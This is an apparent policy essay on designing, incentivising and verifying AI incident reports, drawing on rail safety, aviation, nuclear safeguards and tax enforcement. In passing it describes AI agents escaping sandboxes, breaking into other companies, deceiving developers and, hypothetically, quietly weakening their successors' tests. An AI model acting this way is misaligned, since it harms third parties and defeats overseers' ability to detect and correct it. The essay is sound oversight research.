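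A standard template would remove some of these differences, but it can keep a poor measure in use. California collected disengagement figures for about ten years before deciding they weren't useful. A measure of AI capability could go out of date much faster, because a test no longer distinguishes between new models once they all pass it. Developers might also focus on the tests in the template and neglect risks it doesn't mention.

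Reporting can also become box-ticking. In the DSA database's first 100 days, Pinterest listed the content type of every record as "other", and was still doing so in late 2025. About 83% of YouTube's early records carried the keyword "other" because the company hadn't finished matching its categories to the database's. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure but warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

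To keep rules from becoming outdated, *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small set of compulsory measures, with optional fields and numbered versions. It acknowledges that standards can favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. The proposal also shows how hard it is to write the compulsory part. Developers would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, but could choose which, so two complete reports might contain different measures. The rule on energy use is better for comparison because it would fix the task, the hardware and the method of measurement.

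A mandatory AI report could combine a short core that every developer completes in the same way with an annex in which it explains whatever the core leaves out:

| | Fixed core | Free technical annex |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Dates of occurrence, detection and notification; numbers of episodes, agents and outside systems, under common counting rules | Cause, logs and what the developer changed |
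| Capability report | Score on a shared test with the same harness, attempts and scoring rule | The developer's own tests, and its highest score by any method |
| Summary of internal use | Share of runs reviewed, under a common definition of a run | How the monitoring works and where it may fail |

For GPT-6 Astra, the core would contain the score from ARC Prize's standard harness, and the annex would contain the higher score from the harness with OpenAI's features. Some of the annex would have to be confidential. Delaney and colleagues propose one format for internal-use reports in California, New York and the EU. They would put descriptions of safeguards against malicious employees in a separate confidential annex, because publishing them could help such employees get around the safeguards.

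The core should distinguish "none", "not known" and "not applicable", since a blank could mean any of these. Software could then reject incomplete or impossible returns before the regulator accepts them, as Trujillo and colleagues (2026) recommend for the DSA. Such checks would have caught X reporting more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, but they wouldn't catch a plausible false figure.

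The same study proposes letting platforms depart from the template under set conditions. Snapchat, for example, had to report the accuracy of its automated moderation by language, but it generally doesn't track the language of posts. It reported accuracy by country instead and explained why. An AI developer that couldn't run a shared test could likewise report a substitute, clearly labelled so that nobody ranks it against results from the shared test.

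The regulator would also need to revise the core on a fixed schedule and require developers to report both the old and new measures for a period after each change. If the same model scored 90% on the old hacking test and 40% on its replacement, readers would know that the new test was harder. If developers reported only the new score, a model that had become more dangerous could appear safer.

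## Why organisations report or stay silent

A good reporting template doesn't help if a developer finds an incident and decides not to report it. The usual argument for penalties is that a company will report if silence would cost it more than reporting. This works only if someone is likely to discover an unreported incident, the penalty exceeds what the company saves by keeping quiet, and the people who know about the incident have the same incentives as the company.

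### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer r, which includes staff time, bad publicity, lawsuits and any delay to a product. If the developer stays silent, someone finds out with probability p. It then bears r anyway, plus a penalty s for the concealment. The expected cost of silence is p(r + s), so reporting is no more expensive than silence when

s ≥ r(1 − p)/p

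If r is $20 million, the penalty must be at least:

| Chance that someone discovers the silence | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million |
| 30% | $47 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 80% | $5 million |
| 95% | $1.05 million |

If the chance of discovery is 30%, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 2% of the fine needed. For that fine to be enough on its own, the chance of discovery would have to be just over 95%.

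The $20 million figure is only an illustration. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a report may bring little publicity and few lawsuits. If reporting cost $400,000, a $1 million fine would be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice at a 30% chance of discovery. But if a report led the developer to postpone a major release, reporting could cost far more than $20 million.

The chance of discovery also depends on the type of incident. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may notice, although two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not. SB 53 makes a model's deception of its developer reportable even without harm. Probably only employees will ever see the evidence of such deception, so failing to report it may need the largest penalty.

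### What else concealment can cost

A developer caught hiding an incident has more to lose than the fine. Cruise's fines over its crash reports came to about $2.1 million, but it also lost its permits to run driverless cars in California. An AI developer could face investors' lawsuits, lose government contracts or provoke stricter laws. For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.01 per cent fall in value costs shareholders $50 million, which would fill the gap in the example.

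But only the extra loss from concealment counts towards s. Customers who leave because an agent attacked another company would have left even if the developer had reported the attack promptly, so losing them is part of r. The managers who choose silence may also have moved to other jobs by the time anyone finds out.

There is some evidence that companies respond to reporting duties and to the loopholes in them. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American state laws on data breaches. Where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

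### A lower sanction for those who report

A government can also make reporting the cheaper choice by reducing what it costs. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how far it can do this without encouraging the harmful act. In their model, an offender who reports pays one sanction, and an offender whom the authority catches pays a higher one instead. Offenders report if

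sanction for reporting ≤ p × sanction if caught

Suppose the fine for causing some harm is $50 million and the authority catches 30% of offenders. A company that causes the harm and stays silent expects to pay $15 million. If the authority lowers the fine to $15 million, or slightly less, for companies that report themselves, they will report. A company deciding whether to risk the harm still expects to pay about $15 million, so the lower fine doesn't weaken deterrence.

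The authority also saves money. Suppose 40 out of 100 companies cause the harm. Without self-reporting, the authority inspects 30 companies to give each a 30% chance of inspection. If the 40 offenders report themselves, it can keep the same chance by inspecting only 18 of the other 60. Those inspections will find nothing, but without them offenders would have no reason to report. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

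The same reasoning limits how lenient the authority can be. If a company could avoid the fine entirely by reporting the harm it caused, the law would no longer deter it from causing the harm.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that offenders know what they have done and that an inspection always reveals the truth. Neither assumption is safe for an AI developer. California's SB 53 also differs from the model because it does not make having an incident an offence. A developer that reports on time pays no fine for the incident, but its report could reveal something the law does penalise, such as a breach of its own safety framework, or help a victim sue.

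### Targets and contracts at Network Rail

In the model, a company is a single decision-maker, but the first person to know about an incident is often a junior employee or a contractor. A British case shows what can happen when that person's incentives differ from the company's.

Network Rail owns and maintains most of Britain's railway tracks. The law required it to report major injuries to workers, such as broken bones, and "lost time" injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that Network Rail and its contractors had reported only about one lost-time injury for each major one. Less serious injuries are normally more common, so the regulator expected at least two.

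Network Rail's chairman asked RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years in the two divisions responsible for maintenance and construction projects. That was 37% to 42% of the total in those divisions, compared with 27% to 34% across the whole company.

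Most of this under-reporting was deliberate. Some front-line workers chose not to report injuries they knew they should report, some managers offered incentives not to report, and some contractors had unwritten policies against reporting. RSSB traced this to pressure, and in some cases fear, that arose from measures intended to improve safety. Network Rail had set numerical safety targets, ranked performance in league tables and included contract requirements that depended on the number of reported injuries. It had also cut costs in ways that led its main contractors to use many more temporary workers on "zero-hours" contracts, which guarantee no work.

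RSSB found no evidence that directors had told anyone to hide injuries. The directors attributed the falling accident rate to better equipment and working practices. RSSB also concluded that bonuses weren't a significant cause of under-reporting, because injury figures were only indirectly linked to pay.

Contractors could lose future work by reporting an injury. A temporary worker who reported one might not be called back, and would pay none of the company's fine for failing to report. A larger fine for Network Rail might even have increased underreporting if managers had responded by pressing contractors harder to keep the number of reported injuries down.

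The estimate depends on RSSB's assumption that there should be 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for each major one, and the people it interviewed weren't a representative sample. The best evidence is the rise in the two divisions' ratio to 2.7, which began in the summer of 2010, after the regulator raised the problem. It is unlikely that minor injuries alone had suddenly become so much more common. If anything, the estimate may be too low, because Network Rail had also failed to report some major injuries.

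RSSB blamed the combination of targets and Network Rail's culture, and argued that targets can work in a company that treats missed targets as a chance to learn. That may be true, but a company can drop a target much faster than it can change its culture. Network Rail (2011) responded with extra guidance and training on the reporting rules. The following year, RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* reported that the company received 1,200 near-miss reports in 2011, compared with about 35,000 a year at the oil company Shell. Shell was larger, but by less than the 29-fold difference in reports, so size alone doesn't explain the gap.

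AI regulators and government buyers could repeat this mistake. If a government department preferred to buy from the developer with the fewest reported incidents, every developer would have a reason to report fewer. A research team inside a company could also have a reason to stay silent if it expected to lose its computing time whenever it reported that an agent had left its sandbox.

### Denmark's aviation law

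In 1997, before Denmark tried protecting people who made safety reports, a freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to disclose the contents of those reports. Airlines objected, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a talk by one of the authority's directors, Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*.

Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics must now report safety problems, and can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody can prosecute or discipline them over a mistake they report within 72 hours. The protection doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. Reports are confidential, and anyone who breaches that confidentiality commits an offence. An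 employer can still retrain a controller or remove one who is no longer competent, but not as a punishment.

The law also uses the fact that two people often see the same event. If a controller makes a mistake and the pilot reports it, the controller keeps the protection only by also reporting it. A controller who suspects that the pilot will report the mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it too, much as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

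Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75% under Denmark's new reporting system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About a quarter came from air traffic control, and these included many events that nobody had previously reported. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen.

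Some of the 75% increase may have been a recovery from the earlier fall. If flight reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law came in, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level. The law introduced a duty to report, confidentiality and immunity at the same time, so the increase can't show which mattered most. The earlier fall is better evidence on confidentiality, because it followed the authority's disclosures and came before the other two changes.

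### When more reports are good news

As with recorded crime, a rise in reports can reflect better reporting. Denmark's 75% increase could have occurred with no change in safety if, for example, the share of events that flight crews reported rose from 40% to 70%. A regulator that treated the increase as a sign of worsening safety might punish crews for reporting more honestly.

Comparing reports with events that are harder to hide, such as major injuries, can help show whether safety has got worse. At Network Rail, reports of minor injuries rose relative to reports of major ones, which suggested that reporting had improved.

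In 2002, Danish private pilots were involved in 23 reported runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission or by mistake. The authority ran a safety campaign that autumn, and the number rose to 52 in 2003. It then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The campaign probably caused the initial rise by making pilots more likely to recognise and report incursions. The later fall looks like a real improvement because reporting in general did not collapse, though pilots may have become less willing to report this particular mistake.

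Suppose California protected developers that reported near misses, and the number of reports tripled in a year. If outside researchers and victims discovered about as many incidents as before, the increase would more likely reflect better reporting than more incidents. If their discoveries also tripled, there would be reason to worry that incidents were becoming more common.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

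A safe harbour is a rule that limits how a report can be used against the organisation or person who made it. It might prevent a regulator from imposing a fine, keep the report out of court, or only stop officials from using the report itself as evidence. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but doesn't stop the state from using them against the developer.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a report can expose a developer to lawsuits, and that a duty to disclose safety test results may discourage thorough testing. They recommend liability safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors worked there. The company could benefit from the proposal, though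 the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

More recently, GovAI proposed that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, alongside independent investigations of serious incidents. In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended in October 2026 that the government expand "limited use protections", which restrict how officials taking enforcement action against a company can use information it volunteered. Piper Alderman notes that the government didn't mention these protections in its November announcement, though it did accept a separate recommendation to explore something similar.

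A safe harbour for developers that report promptly can also shield negligence. Suppose engineers warn a developer that its sandbox is faulty, and the developer ignores them to save a week. Its agents escape and do $100 million of damage to a hospital group's computers. If a prompt report protected the developer from all liability, the hospitals would bear the loss and the next developer would have less reason to repair its sandbox. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore favours liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor". It was assessing a framework in which government evaluators couldn't block a model's release, so preventing harm would depend more on liability.

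This is a good argument against complete immunity, but a much weaker one against a narrow safe harbour. Denmark's law wouldn't protect the developer in this example, because it excludes accidents and gross negligence. A limited-use rule would stop the regulator from using the report to fine the developer, but could leave the hospitals free to sue with their own evidence. The argument is weaker still for near misses, since nobody has suffered harm that needs compensation. Wei and Heim find general agreement in the research that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished for them.

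The aviation evidence applies only partly to AI companies. Denmark protects individuals who may lose their licences, whereas most AI proposals would protect companies that can afford lawyers and fines. The closest equivalent would be protecting an engineer who set up a sandbox wrongly from dismissal or prosecution. Gross negligence, which is excepted from protection, is also easier to recognise in a cockpit than in an AI laboratory, where there are few settled standards of care. A developer that can't tell whether the exception applies to it may say nothing.

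Protection alone may not persuade companies to take part. People trust America's Aviation Safety Reporting System partly because NASA runs it rather than the aviation regulator. But Wei and Heim describe a similar NASA-run scheme for American railways that only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. Some of those later left because they thought it didn't work.

Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely both encourage people to share their mistakes and hold them responsible for harm. For AI, this suggests a confidential channel for near misses, run by a body that can't impose fines, and a separate compulsory channel for serious incidents. A developer shouldn't be able to avoid the compulsory channel by calling a serious incident a near miss, so the body running that channel would need enough of the facts to check.

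### Employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection makes a hidden incident more likely to come out. If ten employees know about an incident and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one tells them is about 10%. If 100 employees know, it is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Employees' decisions about whether to report are not independent, since they have the same managers and often own shares in the company. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, yet California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of this from another government agency.

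SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these rules cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and sees an agent leave its sandbox may not be covered. Another California law protects employees in general who report suspected violations, but it may not help if the developer could lawfully keep the escape quiet.

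Developers have legitimate concerns about wider whistleblower protection. An employee could reveal how a safeguard works, or present an ordinary disagreement about risk as a scandal. Revealing a safeguard is less of a concern when the employee goes to a regulator that can keep secrets rather than to the press. Managers might also respond to wider protection by telling fewer people about incidents, which would make disclosures less likely and the incidents harder to investigate.

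Protection from dismissal may not be enough to make speaking up worthwhile. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays some whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. A similar reward under SB 53 would be at most $300,000 per violation, which could be less than a senior AI researcher would lose if the company's shares fell.

### Whether developers have reason to mislead

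Charnock and colleagues think developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" in reports on their internal use of AI, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage the risks from this use. This creates a written record that regulators and others can use if a developer's claims later turn out to be incomplete or false.

Detailed public promises make it easier to prove that a company broke them, so it faces worse consequences if caught. OpenAI and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures suggest that they see some advantage in openness.

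But a written record helps only if someone discovers that it is wrong. In the model, the record raises s but has little effect on p. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports on internal use will be hard for outsiders to verify, and that a developer could understate its models' risks if nobody could check. They also note that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. A developer could then mislead readers with a report that it sincerely believes.

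The claim is most plausible for large, well-known developers that depend on the trust of governments and business customers. It is weaker for a start-up with one promising model and too little revenue for SB 53's fines to apply, which would face only the other consequences of concealment. If an incident report might scare off its next investor, the start-up could reasonably conclude that silence is worth the risk.

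## Checking that reports are correct and complete

A start-up tempted to stay silent will consider how likely anyone is to check. A regulator has to check whether what the developer declared is true and whether it declared everything. Nuclear inspectors call these correctness and completeness. They can test correctness by examining the declared items, but to test completeness they have to look for items that were not declared.

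### What a random sample can show

Auditors rarely check every entry in a long list. If 5% of the entries are wrong and an auditor checks 59 at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong entry is 95% (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). Rarer errors need much larger samples:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

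The length of the list hardly matters if it is much longer than the sample. But the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong entry. If 5% of entries are wrong, an auditor who recognises only half of them has a 78% chance of finding one in 59 checks. A clean sample makes an error rate of 5% or more unlikely, but the list may still contain errors.

None of this helps establish whether the reports are complete. An auditor could check every report a developer filed, find no errors, and still not know about events the developer left out.

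A re-audit of the developer's log of agent activity would find some of the missing events, but the log itself may be incomplete. To check it, the auditor could compare the log with the developer's record of computing time, and then compare that record with the number of chips the developer owns. Eventually the auditor has to check against a record that the developer doesn't control.

### Nuclear material

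Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are inspections of their nuclear material. Each country gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of all the material and facilities the rules cover, and then reports changes. Inspectors visit the facilities, examine the records, and count and measure the material.

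Their central calculation is the material balance. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation, which in words is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Receipts include any other increases, such as material the plant produces, and shipments include any other decreases. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and ends with 512 kg, then 8 kg is unaccounted for. For sealed items that inspectors can count, this amount should be zero. Any other result needs investigating, though it may be an accounting mistake.

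A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never finds that exactly zero material is missing, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore check whether the missing amount is too large for measurement error to explain, using a threshold that honest plants will rarely exceed. According to a safeguards glossary on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the chance of a false alarm is usually 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate.

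The table shows what follows if someone removes 8 kg of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb, and the false alarm rate is 5%:

| Measurement error (standard deviation) | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |
| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% |
| 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% |

The last row is plausible. A large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and a 1% error would be 80 kg. With an error that large, the yearly balance is barely more likely to raise an alarm after a theft than without one. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that inspectors can calculate the balance more often and that they also use seals and cameras.

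Even a perfect balance covers only the material the country declared. If a secret plant gets its uranium from a secret source, the declared figures will still add up.

### Iraq in 1991

For two decades the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared facilities and evaluated each facility separately. It routinely inspected Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site.

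After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear activities and open them to inspection. Iraq's early declarations left out its main effort to enrich uranium, and Iraq began to admit the work only after inspectors had photographed the equipment. According to the IAEA, the press had speculated about secret activities for years, but no hard information was available. National governments held what little information there was, and after the war they passed some of it to the inspectors.

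Iraq's secret programme is strong evidence that checking declared sites can miss a large undeclared programme. It is weaker evidence that wider inspections will find such a programme, because the inspectors in Iraq had leads from foreign governments and exceptional powers over a country that had just lost a war.

The IAEA had more legal authority before 1991 than it used. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a country reported. The agreement also allowed "special inspections" at other places if the country's information was inadequate. But on routine inspections, inspectors could visit only agreed points in declared facilities, and the agency did not look for undeclared ones.

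In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors analysed samples and found signs that it had done so several times. Measuring declared material gave them a clue to undeclared material because a physical sample can carry traces of its history that an entry in a list does not. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

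### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. Those that sign must also describe activities that need not involve nuclear material, such as some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They must report exports of certain equipment, which lets the agency ask where a shipment went. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

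The protocol adds to the IAEA's tools more than to its authority. In its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the IAEA explains that under the older agreements it could already check whether reports were complete but had limited means of doing so.

South Korea's experience suggests that the wider questions help. In 2004, months after its protocol came into force, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. A country determined to cheat might lie in the wider declaration too, but it would have to invent more details that an inspector could contradict.

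The IAEA words its yearly conclusions to show whether it has established only that a country's reports are correct or also that they are complete. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 countries. For another 61 countries with the protocol in force, it could conclude this only about declared material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency again reached the broader conclusion for 75 countries for 2025 and was still evaluating 63. An AI regulator could likewise state whether it had only found a developer's reports to be true or had also looked for omissions.

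All these checks depend on inspectors having access. The IAEA reached no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material at several Iranian facilities. In June 2026, ABC News reported that the agency had been unable to inspect the sites affected by the previous year's war (*UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). In November, Iran had still not let inspectors into an enrichment plant or shown them its design, according to CNA (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

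A failed inspection doesn't prove that a country has hidden anything. The agency couldn't reach the broader conclusion for Ukraine either, because it couldn't verify some declared material. The European Union attributes this to conditions outside Ukraine's control and notes that the agency found no sign of a proliferation concern there.

### Biological weapons returns

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, which now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. A small UN office collects the reports but has no power to check them.

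In recent years a little over half of the Biological Weapons Convention's roughly 190 members have sent a return, up from fewer than half for most of the 2010s, but that figure measures only participation. A regulator that counted returns would have recorded the Soviet Union as a cooperative member, because it took part from the beginning. At the same time it was running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

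Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Biological weapons programmes are hard to identify through inspections because they can use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory and need only a little starting material. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider verification again, among other things.

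The returns still have some use. If a government lists four high-security laboratories and satellite images suggest a fifth, others can ask about the discrepancy. But the convention doesn't make anyone responsible for obtaining the images.

### A banned gas in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11 for most uses by 2010. Manufacturers had used this gas to make insulating foam. Countries report their production every year, and by 2010 the reported total was close to zero.

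Scientists can check that total without visiting a factory, because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for about 50 years. The calculation resembles a material balance:

emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed naturally

With emissions falling, the amount in the air should have declined steadily. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, higher than in 2002 to 2012.

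Old foam leaks the gas, so emissions can occur without new production. Montzka and colleagues considered whether faster leaks or changes in air circulation could explain the increase, and concluded that new, unreported production was likely. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. Later measurements showed that both regional and global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

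No country could have altered this evidence, whereas Chinese officials had found ways to tamper even with automated pollution monitors. But the method took about five years to produce a public warning, and the stations were too far from many parts of the world to locate the rest of the increase. It also measured only the total, so people on the ground had to find the companies responsible.

### Income that someone else also reports

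Tax authorities use a cheaper check, in which a computer compares each person's return with what employers and banks report paying that person.

Henrik Kleven and colleagues compared tax evasion on income that someone else reports with evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Danish authorities thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The audits found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that someone else reported, compared with around 40% of the income that only they reported. Overall evasion was only about 2% because someone else reported most Danish income.

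The two kinds of income also differ in other ways. For example, a self-employed builder may have more chances to cheat than a teacher. But many people had both kinds, and their evasion was concentrated in the part that nobody else reported. This suggests that the second report mattered more than the person's honesty. The 40% figure may be too low, since auditors can miss cash payments that left no record.

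American tax figures show the same pattern. In October 2024 the Internal Revenue Service projected that taxpayers had failed to pay $696 billion on time for the 2022 tax year. It estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and about 55% of income that others rarely report.

An employer has little reason to help a worker underreport wages. It can usually deduct wages from its own taxable profit, and everyone who saw the payroll would have to keep quiet about a false figure. When both parties gain from a false report, as when a customer pays a builder less for going without a receipt, the second source is much weaker or doesn't exist.

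Checking a report against a second source can also shift the cheating to figures that source doesn't cover well. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied Ecuadorian companies. When the tax authority told companies that other records showed higher sales than they had declared, many raised their declared sales. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of sales, so they paid hardly any more tax. The authority had good outside evidence on sales but much less on costs.

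### What could serve as a second source for AI

No single record would do for AI what a payroll does for tax. The best candidates each cover a different part of what developers report:

| Second source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | A large model that the developer didn't declare | Most incidents, which need little computing |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Entries that someone changed or deleted | Events that nobody logged |
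| Reports from affected companies | Break-ins that the developer left out | Events inside the developer, and break-ins the victim didn't notice |
| Government testing | Abilities that the developer understated | Models that the developer didn't hand over |

Computing records come closest to a material balance. A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of full speed, can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If its declared training, research and customer use add up to 2 × 10²⁶, the other 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be enough to train an undeclared model above the American threshold.

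But the calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of how hard the chips worked. If they ran at 30% of full speed, the gap shrinks to about 0.3 × 10²⁶ and there may be nothing to explain. A regulator would need measurements of chip use rather than an assumption. Cloud companies already measure this to bill their customers, but some developers own their data centres, and others rent from a cloud company that is also a major investor in them. A cloud company that invests in a developer is less independent of it than an ordinary employer is of its staff.

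Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a more demanding system. Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. An inspector could then repeat parts of the training to check the record. To find training that the developer hadn't declared, inspectors would also track who owned the chips, much as the IAEA asks about exports of equipment. The system is only a design, and it would be much easier to apply to new chips than to the millions already in use.

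Logs record what the computing was for. To make later changes detectable, a developer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each day's log and send it to the regulator. Changing a single character of the log would change the hash, so the regulator could later check whether a log was the original without having seen it before. If the entries are numbered, a missing one will also leave a gap. The developer should send the hash promptly and produce the log on machines its agents can't control, because a matching hash shows only that the log hasn't changed since the hash was sent, not that the log is true.

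Companies whose systems an agent has entered are the most independent source, but Anthropic's break-ins showed that they may not notice. They may also not know whose agent it was. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). This would help a victim name the developer if the agent identified itself honestly, but an agent that had escaped its sandbox might not.

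Some service providers could report routinely, as employers do, rather than only after harm occurs. The web-scanning service that Transluce searched had recorded months of agent activity before anyone recognised it. A duty to search such records would need narrow limits, because the records also contain a lot of information about ordinary people. As in Ecuador, better evidence about public websites could leave activity on private networks as the easiest to omit from reports.

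Government tests check a capability report against the model itself. But even a perfect test of the model on sale wouldn't reveal a stronger one that only employees can use. Capture-recapture can sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete sources to estimate how many events both missed, but it can't account for events that neither source could have recorded.

### Why internal use is hard to see

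When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal use gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to release.

This argument is slightly too strong. In 2026, outsiders traced OpenAI's internal agents across public websites because those agents had found ways onto the internet. But the argument holds for an agent that stays inside the developer's network. If such an agent quietly weakened the tests that its successor had to pass, customers and website owners would see no sign of it.

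Internal models can also be riskier than those on sale. Kwon and Casper note that companies use versions without the usual refusals for research, and may let them change code or start training runs. These models can also change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and give it new tools every day in February. By March, the model could be quite different from the one in the January report, even if that report was correct and no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria.

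The laws require companies to submit little that a regulator could use to check their reports. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, California and New York both required summaries of internal risk assessments but not the data behind them, and neither had an independent way to verify the summaries. In Europe, the detailed model reports under the Code of Practice cover only models that go on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly gets a general description of the company's safety processes.

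This fits poorly with the description of SB 53 as "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's report on that approach itself says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. The state now has reports to verify, which is a necessary start, but few ways to verify them.

Regulators in some other industries see more than summaries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before testing a new drug on people. Both arrangements involve valuable secrets, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason to limit a regulator to summaries.

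### A register of developers and models

A regulator can't notice that a report is missing unless it knows who should have sent one. New York requires large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no such register, so its officials have to work out themselves which companies the law covers.

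The register matters little for the best-known developers, since anyone who follows the industry could name most of them. It is more useful for finding a company that has trained a large model without selling it, or that has just crossed the revenue threshold. It also puts a company that files nothing clearly in violation, since an unregistered company can't claim that it registered and had nothing to report. New York's duty to register doesn't cover developers below that threshold, though they must also report incidents, so the register is an incomplete list of developers that might have to report one.

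Kwon and Casper point out a larger gap in the New York register, which identifies companies but not their internal models. Hadfield proposes registering the models themselves. A developer would confidentially tell the government how much computing and data it used, what tests it ran, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks, with penalties for fraud and omissions.

Under Hadfield's proposal, business customers would provide a second check, because they would have to confirm that a model was registered, just as American employers must confirm that a new worker may legally work. A developer that failed to register would then lose sales even if the government hadn't found it. This seems likely to work well for models on the market. It would do much less for a model that the developer keeps for itself, since no customer would be checking.

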